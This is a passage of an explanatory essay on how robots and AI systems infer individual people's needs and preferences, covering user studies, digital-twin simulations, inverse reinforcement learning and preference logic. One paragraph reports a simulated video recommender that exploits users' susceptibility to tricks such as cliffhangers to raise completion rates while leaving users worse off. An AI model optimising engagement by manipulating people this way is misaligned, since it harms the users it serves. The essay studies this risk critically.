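Ding and colleagues tested AToM-Bot on 16 everyday scenarios in offices, kitchens, living rooms and home gyms. All the scenarios are based on the assumption that the needs are common enough to recognise without any information about the individual.

A group of 118 people aged 18 to 33 looked at each picture, wrote down what they thought the person needed, and then rated the robot's answer from 1 to 7. They did the same for the solutions, and then rated still frames from videos of the robot at work. The average ratings were 6.42 for the needs, 6.15 for the solutions and 6.17 for the execution, although the paper's abstract gives slightly lower figures (6.19, 5.96 and 5.98). The videos showed only successful attempts, so the execution rating leaves out the 49 failures.

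The similarity scores were lower, and the paper gives two versions of them. In the text, the robot's answers were 72.8% similar to people's answers for needs and 69.6% for solutions, but the averages in the results table are 59.2% and 49.0%. Both versions probably overstate the similarity, because a program sorted people's answers into groups with similar meanings, assigned the robot's answer to one group, and compared it only with the answers there. On average, that group held 57% of people's answers about needs, so even onlookers often disagreed about what the person needed.

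The 118 raters judged pictures of other people, and Ding and colleagues report no ratings from the people pictured. A high score therefore shows that the robot's suggestion seems sensible to a young adult looking at a stranger. This is useful because a robot that brought a blanket to someone sweating on an exercise bike would score badly. But the raters knew no more about the person's tastes than the robot did, and they couldn't see whether the person drank the water or pushed it away.

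One scenario resembles the tea cup example. A person yawns over a laptop, and the model suggests fetching a drink from the coffee maker to reduce fatigue. Raters gave the model's account of the needs 6.27 but its solutions only 5.42, and their ratings of the solutions varied about twice as much. It's easy to agree that someone who yawns is tired, but whether coffee would help depends on how much she has already drunk, how she sleeps and whether she likes it. Ding and colleagues noticed a similar problem in the scenario with spicy food and a stomach ache, where people's solutions differed from the robot's mostly because of cultural background, so the assumption that everyone needs the same thing didn't always hold even in their 16 simple scenarios.

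### Thirty people acting out their needs

GPT-4V is now an old model, and a single photograph leaves out speech and movement. Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Action Reasoning for Proactive Robots from Human-Centered Multimodal Observations*, tried newer models on ProAction, their collection of about 10,000 recordings, each 5 to 15 seconds long. Thirty participants, all with a background in electronics or electrical engineering, acted out 12 everyday situations, some with sound only, some with video only and some with both.

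Each recording needed a reference answer, a short description of what a robot should do. Google's Gemini-3 described the scene, then ChatGPT proposed four actions based on factors such as urgency, effort and risk. Human annotators watched or listened to the recording and chose, combined or rewrote the proposals. They changed 98.17% of the proposals and edited more than half of the characters on average, so the final answers were largely their own. Separately, three annotators wrote actions for 200 recordings without seeing the proposals, and their answers were close in meaning.

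Gu and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen2.5-Omni, on these answers and called the result MMC2Act. They tested it on new recordings of the people it had trained on, and on recordings of people it had never seen or heard. These are the results for sound and video together, scored by how similar in meaning each model's sentence was to the reference answer, with 100 as a perfect match:

| Model | Familiar people | Unseen people |
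|---|---|---|
| MMC2Act | 67.8 | 50.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni without the training | 43.0 | 41.7 |
| Gemini-3 | 40.5 | 41.6 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 37.6 | 39.7 |

The general models did about equally well on both groups, so the unseen people weren't simply harder to read. MMC2Act scored about 18 points lower on the unseen people, and its lead over the untrained version of the same model shrank from 25 points to 8. Each of the thirty participants made, on average, more than 300 recordings of only 12 situations. MMC2Act could therefore have learned how particular engineers act cold or sad, which wouldn't help it with new people. With sound alone or video alone, at least one general model slightly outscored MMC2Act on unseen people by this measure.

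A model also scores higher on these measures if it writes like the annotators, which MMC2Act had learned to do and the others hadn't. Five people therefore rated 500 of the answers without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred MMC2Act to both Gemini-2.5 and the untrained Qwen on all five criteria, with the widest margins on helpfulness and understanding the need. The training improved the suggestions, at least as judged by onlookers.

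MMC2Act goes straight from the recording to an action, without much reasoning about needs. When Gu and colleagues also trained it to write out the person's state or need, its scores rose by only 1.53% on average. This is surprising because listing states first helped AToM-Bot a lot, though AToM-Bot's model had not been trained on the task and may have relied more on the prompt.

ProAction can't show whether a suggestion was what the person wanted. Someone acting thirsty for a camera may not want a drink, so the annotators' judgements can't be checked against a real want. The researchers also checked that the behaviour in each recording fitted the intended situation, which favours needs that are easy to see. A woman who puts down an empty cup and goes on typing gives a much fainter sign of thirst than an actor who has to convey it in ten seconds.

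Gu and colleagues installed MMC2Act on a humanoid robot, which took 3.1 seconds on average to respond. When a person seemed excited, MMC2Act proposed celebrating with him, and the robot waved. Under the same conditions, the untrained Qwen only asked for clarification. Gu and colleagues present this as a shortcoming, but they also list acting too readily on ambiguous evidence as one of MMC2Act's failures. Asking is a fairly good response when it is unclear whether someone wants tea, though it would be a poor one if the person were choking.

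*EmpathyAgent* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) gives the model some information about the individual, which AToM-Bot and ProAction do not. Its benchmark has 10,000 samples in a simulated home, built from 100 invented characters with jobs, hobbies, personalities and life histories. A model sees a character do something, such as sit on the sofa and sigh, and has to plan a kind response. GPT-4o and a smaller open model both did worst at taking account of the character's background and at adapting to the situation. GPT-4o's action plans scored 9.97 out of 10 for feasibility but 5.69 for understanding the individual.

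Those marks came from another language model, GPT-4-turbo, although they agreed fairly well with human ratings on 50 samples. Language models had also written the scenarios and the responses and chosen most of the "more empathetic" ones. Chen and colleagues show that models often fail to use personal details even when they have them. But an invented character can't say what would have helped, so researchers need real people who will answer questions if they want to test whether a model can predict what would help a particular person.

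### A model that answers as you would

The best-known attempt began with *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An automated interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life stories and views on society. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire on topics such as politics, religion and family, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. To simulate a participant, the researchers put the interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. People now often call such a simulation a digital twin.

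People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants answered the questions again two weeks later. The researchers divided the model's accuracy by each person's consistency. If a woman repeats 80 of her 100 answers and the model matches 68, the score is 68/80, or 85%. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains that a score of 1, or 100%, means the model matches a person's answers as well as the person does two weeks later. The 2024 version of the study, which used GPT-4o, became famous for a score of 85% on the General Social Survey.

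How close that is to a copy of the person depends on how well one could predict her answers without knowing anything about her. Park and colleagues have since made this comparison while repeating the simulations with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The participants repeated 79.5% of their own answers. Always giving the most common answer in the sample was right 59.3% of the time, or 75% on the adjusted scale. Simulations based on demographic facts such as age, race and party reached only 60.4%. Interviews raised accuracy to 69.4%, and adding the participant's other survey answers raised it to 72.8%.

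The model with the most information closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the person's consistency in their own answers. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can tell one person from another. The combined simulations also matched the real person more often than they matched a simulation with no personal information (73% against 64%). Simulations from demographics matched the simulation with no personal information more often than they matched the real person.

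The questions suited the method, though. Even after the researchers removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interviews, the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and gave grounds for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, someone who has talked for two hours about church and family has revealed a lot about how she'll answer a survey on religion.

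The economic games are more like choosing a cup of tea, because people had to act and the result affected them. There the extra information didn't help. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys together, while predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour. Three of the researchers have since founded a company that sells such simulations, and a fourth owns shares in it. They collected the data and did the first analyses before the company existed.

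### Predicting the average person

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins on questions further from the information in the model's prompt. The team built the twins from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which about 2,000 Americans had answered more than 500 questions on their personality, thinking skills and economic preferences. In an earlier study, twins from this dataset had scored 88% on the scale adjusted for people's own consistency. Peng's team invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies on topics from luxury goods to hiring by algorithm, and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 measures.

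They scored accuracy by how close each twin's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 is off by one of six possible steps, so it scores 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between twins and people on each measure, which is high when the twins of people who gave high answers also give high answers.

| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
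|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Five hundred answers added almost nothing to the model's accuracy and only weakly helped it rank people. Peng and colleagues illustrate how ranking can improve without accuracy, using two people who rate their lack of control as 2 and 4. If both twins answer 3, each is off by one. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one, but the model has correctly identified who feels less in control. Better ranking is of little benefit to a robot with a single user, since it has to get her answer right and has nobody to rank her against.

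The twins were also too similar to one another. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 measures. On average, their answers were closer to those of a model given no personal information than to those of the people they were meant to imitate. The twins also tended to answer every factual question correctly, which the people did not.

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, made an even simpler comparison. They took the released predictions from three studies, ran the published model from a fourth, and compared the results with a method that gives everybody the average answer to each question. The average did better in all four cases, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. On Twin-2K-500, it reached 92.6% of people's own consistency, while the language model reached 89.0%. A figure like 88% therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned anything about the individual.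 A robot needs other people's answers to the same question to calculate the average, and it won't always have them, though plenty of data exists on common preferences such as liking tea.

Ahn and colleagues divided each answer into parts to see what the models were missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate green tea 60 out of 100 on average and the woman at the desk rates it 85, which is 25 points above average. If only 20 of those points remain when she answers again a month later, the other 5 were noise. If she also tends to rate everything 3 points higher than most people do, the remaining 17 points are specific to her and green tea.

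People in Twin-2K-500 answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. Noise made up 38.8% of the variation around the average answers, and people's general tendency to answer high or low made up 6.4%. The remaining 54.8% was stable and specific to a person on a particular question. The language model recovered about a tenth of this part, while the person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of it.

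One problem is that a profile may contain nothing relevant. The model did much better on ten questions about support for policies than on the others, presumably because the records included related information. This probably also explains most of the difference from Park's results, where the interviews and the survey covered the same parts of life, although Park's team also used a newer model. Irrelevance isn't the whole explanation, since an ordinary statistical regression extracted far more from the same records, though it had the advantage of learning from other participants' answers to the question. Training the language models on people's answers didn't solve the problem, and the two models trained this way recovered less of the specific part than before.

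*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested how well models infer personality and reached much the same conclusion. Many of the models inferred personalities close to those typical of the population, and their low average error did not show that they had captured the individual.

### Somebody else in the same chair

Ahn and colleagues also ran a test that would work well for robots. They randomly reassigned the twins' predictions in Peng's studies, so that each person's answers were compared with predictions made for somebody else. Predictions that contained nothing about the individual would have fitted the new people just as well. Instead, the squared correlation between how far people departed from the average and how far the model predicted they would fell from 4.44% to almost zero. The twins therefore held some personal information, but very little.

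One could do the same with the woman at the desk by putting a colleague in her chair, having him reach for an empty cup in the same way, and seeing whether the robot's suggestion changes. AToM-Bot's should not, because its designers assumed that the individual makes no difference. It finds a plausible need that most onlookers would attribute to anyone in that position. For some needs this is enough. Anyone reading in the dark could use a light, and anyone whose mouth is burning from chilli needs relief, whatever their personality. Recognising such needs is an achievement, and the ratings suggest that current models are fairly good at it.

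To infer what this woman needs, the robot requires evidence that distinguishes her from other people, because she may have given up caffeine or may be leaving in five minutes. The studies of twins show that a lot of information about someone isn't necessarily this kind of evidence. Five hundred answers on other subjects gave the model less information about a particular question than one earlier answer to that question did. If the woman said yes to green tea at three o'clock yesterday, that answer is a better guide for the robot than her age, job and personality scores. If nobody has ever asked her, the robot must look for evidence in what she does.

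## Can wants be read off behaviour?

When the woman at the desk lifts her cup, she gives the robot some evidence about what she in particular wants. People lift cups for many reasons, but presumably those who want tea do it more often than those who don't. Inverse planning uses this kind of evidence to work out which goal would make a person's actions sensible. This reverses ordinary planning, which starts with a goal and works out which actions would reach it.

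### What one reach is worth

The calculation uses Bayes' rule. For a possible goal *g*, an observed action *a* and a situation *s*,

*P*(*g* | *a*, *s*) = *P*(*a* | *g*, *s*) *P*(*g*) / Σ *P*(*a* | *g*′, *s*) *P*(*g*′).

*P*(*g*) is the prior, the probability the robot gave the goal before she moved. *P*(*a* | *g*, *s*) is the likelihood, how probable the action would be if she had that goal. The sum runs over every goal *g*′ on the robot's list, so the new probabilities add up to 1. *P*(*g* | *a*, *s*) is the posterior, the robot's new probability for the goal.

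Suppose the robot starts with a prior of 0.5 that she wants tea. Suppose also, as a stipulation, that she would lift the cup with probability 0.6 if she wanted tea and 0.1 if she didn't. The posterior is

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.30 / 0.35 ≈ 0.86.

Whether 0.86 is high enough to act on depends on how bad a mistake would be. The figure itself depends on a prior that somebody had to choose. If the robot had seen her finish a cup five minutes earlier and started from a prior of 0.2, the same reach would have raised the probability only to 0.6.

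The likelihoods have to come from somewhere too, and most researchers get them by assuming that people are noisily rational. A noisily rational person usually does what is best for her goal, sometimes does something slightly worse, and rarely does something much worse:

*P*(*a* | *g*, *s*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*) / σ) / Σ exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*′) / σ).

This is the softmax function that EMOTE used, with σ added for the amount of noise. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is again the total expected reward from action *a*, here for a person with goal *g*, and the sum covers every action *a*′ open to her. When σ is close to 0, she almost always takes the best action, and when it is very large, she picks almost at random. Raising an action's value by σ multiplies its odds against the alternatives by about 2.7.

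If her only options are lifting the cup and typing on, and σ is 1, the assumed probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 mean that lifting is worth 0.41 more than typing if she wants tea and 2.20 less if she doesn't. A robot that used the same values but assumed she chose more carefully, with σ at 0.5, would put the probability that she wants tea at 0.98. With σ at 2, it would put it at 0.69. The camera footage is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes entirely from the robot's assumption about how carefully she chooses.

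The formula also treats her mistakes as random. If she reaches for the cup four times in an hour and the robot counts each reach as fresh evidence, the odds that she wants tea climb to 1,296 to 1. But if she picks up her cup whenever she is thinking, the fourth reach adds little to what the robot learned from the first. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that people's mistakes are often systematic like this, and that repeated mistakes mislead a method that assumes random ones.

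### Learning a whole reward function

Inverse planning is used to pick a person's goal from a list, while inverse reinforcement learning is used to estimate her whole reward function, which covers how much she values tea, quiet, staying in her chair and everything else that affects her choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace inverse reinforcement learning to a 2000 paper by Ng and Russell and show that economists had independently developed nearly the same mathematics to study people's choices over time.

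A common version treats the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as the warmth of the tea and the number of steps to the kitchen. The program tries a set of weights, works out how a noisily rational person with those weights would behave, and compares this with the recorded behaviour. It adjusts the weights until they make the recorded behaviour as probable as possible.

Both fields use the formula with σ, but they explain the noise differently. In the economists' models, the person always does what is best for her, and she looks erratic only because the observer doesn't know everything that affects her choice, such as her dry throat. In much of machine learning, the randomness is in how she chooses. If the economists are right about the woman at the desk, better sensors would make her more predictable.

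A reward function lets a robot work out what would be good in a situation that nobody has demonstrated, whereas simply copying people works only in situations like those in the recordings. The largest published application, as far as Rawat and Rust know, is in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

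Even for a perfectly rational person, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust give a trivial one that always fits, in which the reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. This assumes that she likes doing whatever she does. Suppose she makes tea only once a day because the kitchen is two floors down. The trivial reward function fits this behaviour, but it would still predict one cup a day if somebody put a kettle on her desk. Moving the kettle is therefore a good experiment. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can determine her rewards, up to a constant that doesn't affect her choices. The proof assumes that we know how she turns rewards into choices.

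### Two unknowns behind every action

Suppose that most days the woman makes tea, gets absorbed in her work and drinks it cold an hour later. If she is good at getting what she wants, she likes cold tea, but if she is forgetful, she may like it hot. A robot has to determine which is true before it can decide whether to bring her a fresh cup.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the word "planner" for whatever connects a person's rewards to her behaviour, including all her biases and lapses. A planner *p* takes a reward function *R* and produces a policy π, which is a full description of what she would do in every situation:

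*p*(*R*) = π.

The robot can observe only the person's behaviour, π, and has to work out both her planner, *p*, and her reward function, *R*. This is a bit like having to name two numbers when told only that they multiply to 12. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and simply produce the behaviour. They assume that the robot already knows exactly what she would do in every situation, so watching her for longer wouldn't solve the problem.

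They construct three pairs that fit any behaviour perfectly. Applied to the reach for the cup, they look like this:

| How she plans | What she values | Why she lifts the cup |
|---|---|---|
| She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | It is the best thing she could do |
| She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | It is the worst thing she could do, and she always does the worst thing |
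| She ignores rewards | 0 for everything | She has no reason |

All three pairs lead to the same predictions about her next movement, but they imply different ways to help her. A robot that believed the middle row would try to stop whatever she was doing.

These three pairs are implausible, but the same trick works on a plausible account of her, in which she likes tea and is fairly good at getting it, apart from some forgetfulness. If we reverse both halves, she hates tea and plans so badly that she keeps ending up with it. The reversed account fits everything she does exactly as well.

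### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Scientists also have endless theories that fit their data, and they use Occam's razor to choose among them, preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this works here. They measured a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program for everything the woman would ever do is a million bits long (the number is invented). Running the planner on the reward function produces her behaviour, so any pair that fits her must be about a million bits long or longer. The pair with no rewards consists of her behaviour plus a short instruction to set every reward to zero, which might add 50 bits. The silly pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits her can be.

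A sensible pair probably has to be longer, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, affects what she will pay for something. A full account would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They argue that a sensible pair is longer but don't prove it. The point about the reversed pair doesn't depend on this, because turning a sensible pair into its opposite takes only two minus signs.

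The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could invent a language in which the right answer is a single character. Rohin Shah, who wrote an introduction to Armstrong's informal version of the result, also cautions that the proof is specific to this measure of simplicity. He thinks it suggests, but doesn't prove, that the methods machine-learning researchers use to favour simple models would fail too.

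One reader of that version thought a little common sense would rule out the reversed rewards. That morning the reader had used a knife to make a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves in the gut, and they thought this one observation was enough. But it rules out the reversed rewards only for someone who already assumes that people don't want to be stabbed. Armstrong replied that each such example excludes only some of the wrong answers, and that supplying enough of them amounts to writing the person's reward function by hand.

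Armstrong and Mindermann call these additions normative assumptions. These cover which rewards a person is likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and a robot can't learn them from observation alone. Noisy rationality and the choice of σ are both examples.

### Alice's poker hand

People who always do the worst thing don't exist, so Armstrong's *Poker example*, which he credits to Xavier O'Rourke, uses a more ordinary person. Alice is in the last round of a poker game against Bob. She has four tens and can lose only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting very confidently and has just raised. Alice must either call, matching his bet so that they compare hands, or fold and give up the money already on the table.

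Alice may think Bob almost certainly doesn't have those two cards, or she may take his confidence as a sign that he does. She may want to win money, or she may be more interested in Bob and hope that a win will put him in a good mood for later in the evening.

| | Alice wants the money | Alice wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| She thinks her hand is better | Calls | Folds |
| She thinks Bob's hand is better | Folds | Calls |

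If she calls, the robot can rule out two of the four combinations. But if it started with all four equally likely, it still gives each motive a probability of one half. It has learned how her belief and motive are related, but nothing about either one separately.

An observer who knew either what a person believed or what they wanted could work out the other from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players in which the researchers could safely assume that the server wants to win the game, so they used the direction of serves to estimate what the players believed about their chances. Leonardo did the reverse, using what its partner believed to infer which snack she wanted. In the tea cup example, the robot has a good idea of what the woman believed but is much less sure whether she reached out of thirst or habit.

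### The reply that people manage it

In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong argues that anyone who infers Alice's wants from her behaviour is already using normative assumptions. He accepts that most people would expect to find out what she wanted by watching her longer, since she might flirt back, confide in a friend, or glimpse Bob's cards and act on what she saw. But one can describe an Alice who wants Bob and yet behaves, in every situation, exactly like someone who wants money. No observation could rule her out, and people dismiss the idea because no human they know is like that.

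*Humans interpreting humans* explains why people make the same assumptions. They judge one another with the same kind of mental machinery, often the machinery they use to understand themselves. Nearly everyone agrees that a man who turns red, shouts and punches you is probably angry, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. Armstrong therefore proposes the new assumption that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about them. If a robot can learn how people interpret each other, it can interpret them in the same way. Armstrong calls learning what people value "impossible in theory, but doable in practice".

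A commenter on the post objected that this only moves the problem, because the rules people use to interpret each other are also hidden in their heads, and behaviour identifies those rules no better than it identifies wants. Armstrong agreed that learning the rules is no easier but thought it could be done by looking at how a mind works inside. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part II*, he describes poker programs that make the same moves in pursuit of different goals. An observer could tell these programs apart by reading their code. A robot in an office has no such access to the woman's brain, so its designers have to supply the assumptions.

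People who agree about Alice may still be wrong, because they may all make the same mistake. The shared model seems good enough for anger and drunkenness, but even close relatives often mispredicted which treatment a patient would want. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, so a robot would have to choose whose model to use.

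Language models are a practical source of these assumptions because they have learned from so much human writing. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that looks for differences in behaviour that an instruction doesn't explain. For example, a user shows a robot how to throw away a can, and moves differently when there is a laptop in the way. The system asks GPT-4 what hidden preferences could explain the difference, such as keeping the can away from electronics, and how likely each one is. If one explanation clearly stands out, the robot adopts it. Otherwise, it can ask the user. Millions of reward functions might fit the two movements, but GPT-4 suggests only a few that would occur to a person.

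### What a room shows about its owner

A robot may be able to learn something about what a person wants before seeing her move. In Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, Alice asks her robot to go to a purple door, and the shortest route would knock over a vase. Nobody has told the robot to be careful, but Alice has been living in the room and would probably have broken the vase by now if she didn't care about it. Similarly, a basket of apples beside a tree suggests that somebody wants apples, because somebody must have picked them.

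The method, from *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), treats the room as the result of past actions by a noisily rational person. For each reward function, the program adds up the probabilities of all the histories that would have ended with the room as it is now:

*P*(room | *R*) = Σ *P*(history | *R*).

It then looks for the reward function that makes the room's current state most probable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice has walked past the vase 20 times, and that each time she had a 10% chance of breaking it if she didn't care about it and a 1% chance if she did. The vase would have survived with probability 0.12 if she didn't care and 0.82 if she did. Starting from even odds, the robot should be 87% sure that she cares. If the vase stands in a far corner and she has passed it only once, the robot should be only 52% sure. Shah and Krasheninnikov found the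 same limitation in their own tests, where the robot learned very little from an intact vase far from Alice's usual path.

Things that took effort to bring about are the best evidence of what a person wants. A half-empty box of green tea beside an unopened box of black suggests that the woman prefers green. Dust on a vase is weak evidence of what its owner wants, because dust settles whether or not she wants it to.

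The original program worked only in tiny grid worlds whose rules it knew in advance, because it had to consider every possible past. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) trained neural networks to work backwards from the present to a person's likely earlier actions. In a physics simulator, their program could reproduce a particular skill after seeing a single moment of someone performing it well.

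If Alice's room is untidy, the program concludes that she doesn't value tidiness, even if she has just asked the robot to clean. It assumes she chose the mess, when she may never have had time to deal with it. Shah and Krasheninnikov added the inferred reward to the requested one, with a weight to balance them, but wrote that it would be better to ask her.

### What she says and what she does

Economists and psychologists have long argued about clashes like the one between Alice's request and her untidy room. Her stated preferences are what she tells people she wants. Her revealed preferences are what an observer would infer from her choices by assuming that she chose what she wanted.

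Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, describe how Netflix first used customers' ratings of DVDs, which are stated preferences, and later switched to what people watched because this served its business better. But behaviour can also mislead. People may click a lot because they can't find what they are looking for, and a program that takes every click as a sign of liking would keep making their search difficult.

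Gorman and Armstrong also simulated a video service. In their model, a user is more likely to finish a video if it suits her preferences and if it uses tricks that work on her, such as cliffhangers. A system that knew each user's preferences and which tricks worked on her, and chose videos only to get them finished, had 77% of its videos finished. Its users ended up at about −2.4 on a scale where 0 is the value of doing something else. A system that picked the video each user would like best had only 46% of its videos finished, but its users ended up at about +3. These figures depend on the assumption that preferences and tricks have equally strong effects, so they illustrate the danger but don't measure its size in real services.

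Stated preferences aren't automatically a better guide than behaviour, since people often don't say what they really want. Suppose the woman says on Monday that she is cutting down on coffee, then has one on Tuesday afternoon. The robot could conclude that she didn't mean what she said, or that Tuesday's coffee was a lapse. Assuming that people know their own reward function and try to maximise it gives the robot no reason to favour either conclusion. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, another of Armstrong's posts, discusses the same problem in procrastination, addiction and prejudice, and suggests counting something as a bias only if the person would call it one herself. The robot could then ask the woman on Wednesday how she would like it to treat her afternoon coffees, although the wording of the question may affect her answer, and she may form a preference only when asked.

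### How much the theorem matters in practice

Google's route planner works although nobody has solved Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Drivers mostly know how to get where they are going, so assuming they are nearly rational does little harm. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews what happens when such an assumption is wrong. According to a 2022 result, a program with the wrong planner almost always infers the wrong reward function. However, a program that assumes noisy rationality can still learn the right way to act, given enough data, if the person takes the best action more often than any other. For example, a robot could still learn to serve hot tea to a woman who sometimes lets hers go cold, but if she did so most days, it would learn to serve it cold.

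A 2023 study found that when actions vary continuously, as the movements of a reaching hand do, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed planner can lead to almost arbitrarily large errors in the estimated rewards. More data doesn't fix this problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes it from ordinary estimation error and notes that when the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, the program still finds a well-defined reward function, but not necessarily the person's own.

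Some researchers have responded by assuming less. Most earlier methods assume that a person's way of acting stays fixed, but someone in a new office may choose Assam all week because she hasn't tried the sencha. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) is about inferring the rewards of a person who is still learning what is good, under weaker assumptions than noisy rationality.

Others settle for less than the full reward function. Rawat and Rust cite work showing that some predictions about new situations are the same under every reward function that fits the data, while others depend heavily on the extra assumptions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions remain possible for an AI system, given the uncertainty about its model of the world. In the same way, a robot doesn't need to know which account of the woman is true if every plausible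 one implies that she would welcome tea.

Schwarzer and colleagues take the most direct way round the theorem by training a program on many examples of people's behaviour, each paired with the correct rewards. The program learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a model of how people plan. One neural network summarises the behaviour, and another uses the summary to estimate the reward of any state. The program scored close to the maximum on an existing test with imperfect planners. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards from even very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

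This works only if the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples, meaning that the same kinds of people act in the same ways for the same reasons. The training examples also need correct rewards. In a simulator, the researchers set them. To build a dataset for tea, somebody would have to film office workers reaching for their cups and ask each one whether she wanted more. The normative assumption would then be that their answers are true. Even then, the program would overestimate how often the woman at the desk wants tea if she fidgets with her cup more than the people in the films did.

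## How can a preference be written into a knowledge base?

Suppose that after some weeks of watching the woman at the desk and asking her questions, the robot has two statements worth keeping. On summer days she prefers cold drinks to hot ones, and with cake she prefers hot drinks to cold ones. *We'll give you what you want* (Abdel-Keream, Bessler and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar pair to show how strongly preferences depend on the situation.

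One hot afternoon in July, a colleague brings her a slice of cake. Her cup is empty. Should the robot fetch iced tea or hot tea? Both statements apply, and they point to different drinks. Someone who knew her would guess or ask. What a robot does depends on how its designer wrote the statements down, and some formats can't hold both of them. (Some assistants avoid the choice of format by storing such sentences as ordinary text.)

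### A number for every outcome

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists once understood utility as an amount of pleasure. In the modern version the preferences come first, and someone constructs numbers to match them. Here an outcome consists of the weather, the cake and the drink, and the numbers are invented:

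| | Iced tea | Hot tea |
|---|---|---|
| Summer day, no cake | 5 | 2 |
| Cooler day, cake | 3 | 6 |
| Summer day, cake | ? | ? |
| Cooler day, no cake | ? | ? |

The two statements determine which number is higher in the top two rows, but not in the others. A utility function needs a number in every cell, so the designer has to make some up. The robot will then fetch a drink in July without hesitation, and nothing in the table shows that the number it acted on came from a programmer and not from her.

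Filling in every cell also takes too long. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) point out in *CP-nets* that the number of outcomes grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 outcomes. A common shortcut is to score each feature separately and add up the scores. If a cold drink gets 3 points on a summer day and a hot drink gets 4 points with cake, hot tea wins by 1 point when she has cake in July. If the scores are swapped, iced tea wins. The result depends on how strongly she feels about each preference, and neither statement includes that.

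A utility function also assumes that she can rank any two outcomes or is indifferent between them. The Encyclopedia describes three kinds of gap in a ranking. She may have an unexamined preference about hot days with cake, which a moment's reflection would reveal. The matter may be open, so that she could settle it either way. Or she may be unable to compare the options at all, as people may be when choosing between losing the pyramids and losing the giant panda. There is a correct answer for the designer to find only if she already has a preference.

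Indifference is also hard to represent with numbers. The Encyclopedia gives the example of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the one before. If a designer gives neighbouring cups the same number because nobody can taste the difference between them, all 1,000 cups get the same number, and the robot might serve the sweetest one to someone who takes no sugar. The designer can avoid this by giving each cup a slightly different number and having the robot ignore very small differences.

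### Everything else being equal

Logicians have tried to work with statements like hers directly, without numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) traces the field to books by Sören Halldén in 1957 and Georg Henrik von Wright in 1963, who added a symbol for "better than" to ordinary logic. With ∧ for "and", the two statements become

(cold ∧ summer) > (hot ∧ summer)

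(hot ∧ cake) > (cold ∧ cake).

Someone who says she prefers cold drinks to hot ones on a summer day presumably means drinks that are otherwise alike, since she wouldn't prefer a glass of cold dishwater to every hot drink. Philosophers call this a ceteris paribus preference, one that holds when everything else is equal. Hansson (2009), in *Pairwise Combinative Preferences*, recalls telling his wife that a round table would be better than a square one for their living room, by which he meant a round table of about the same height, wood, finish and price.

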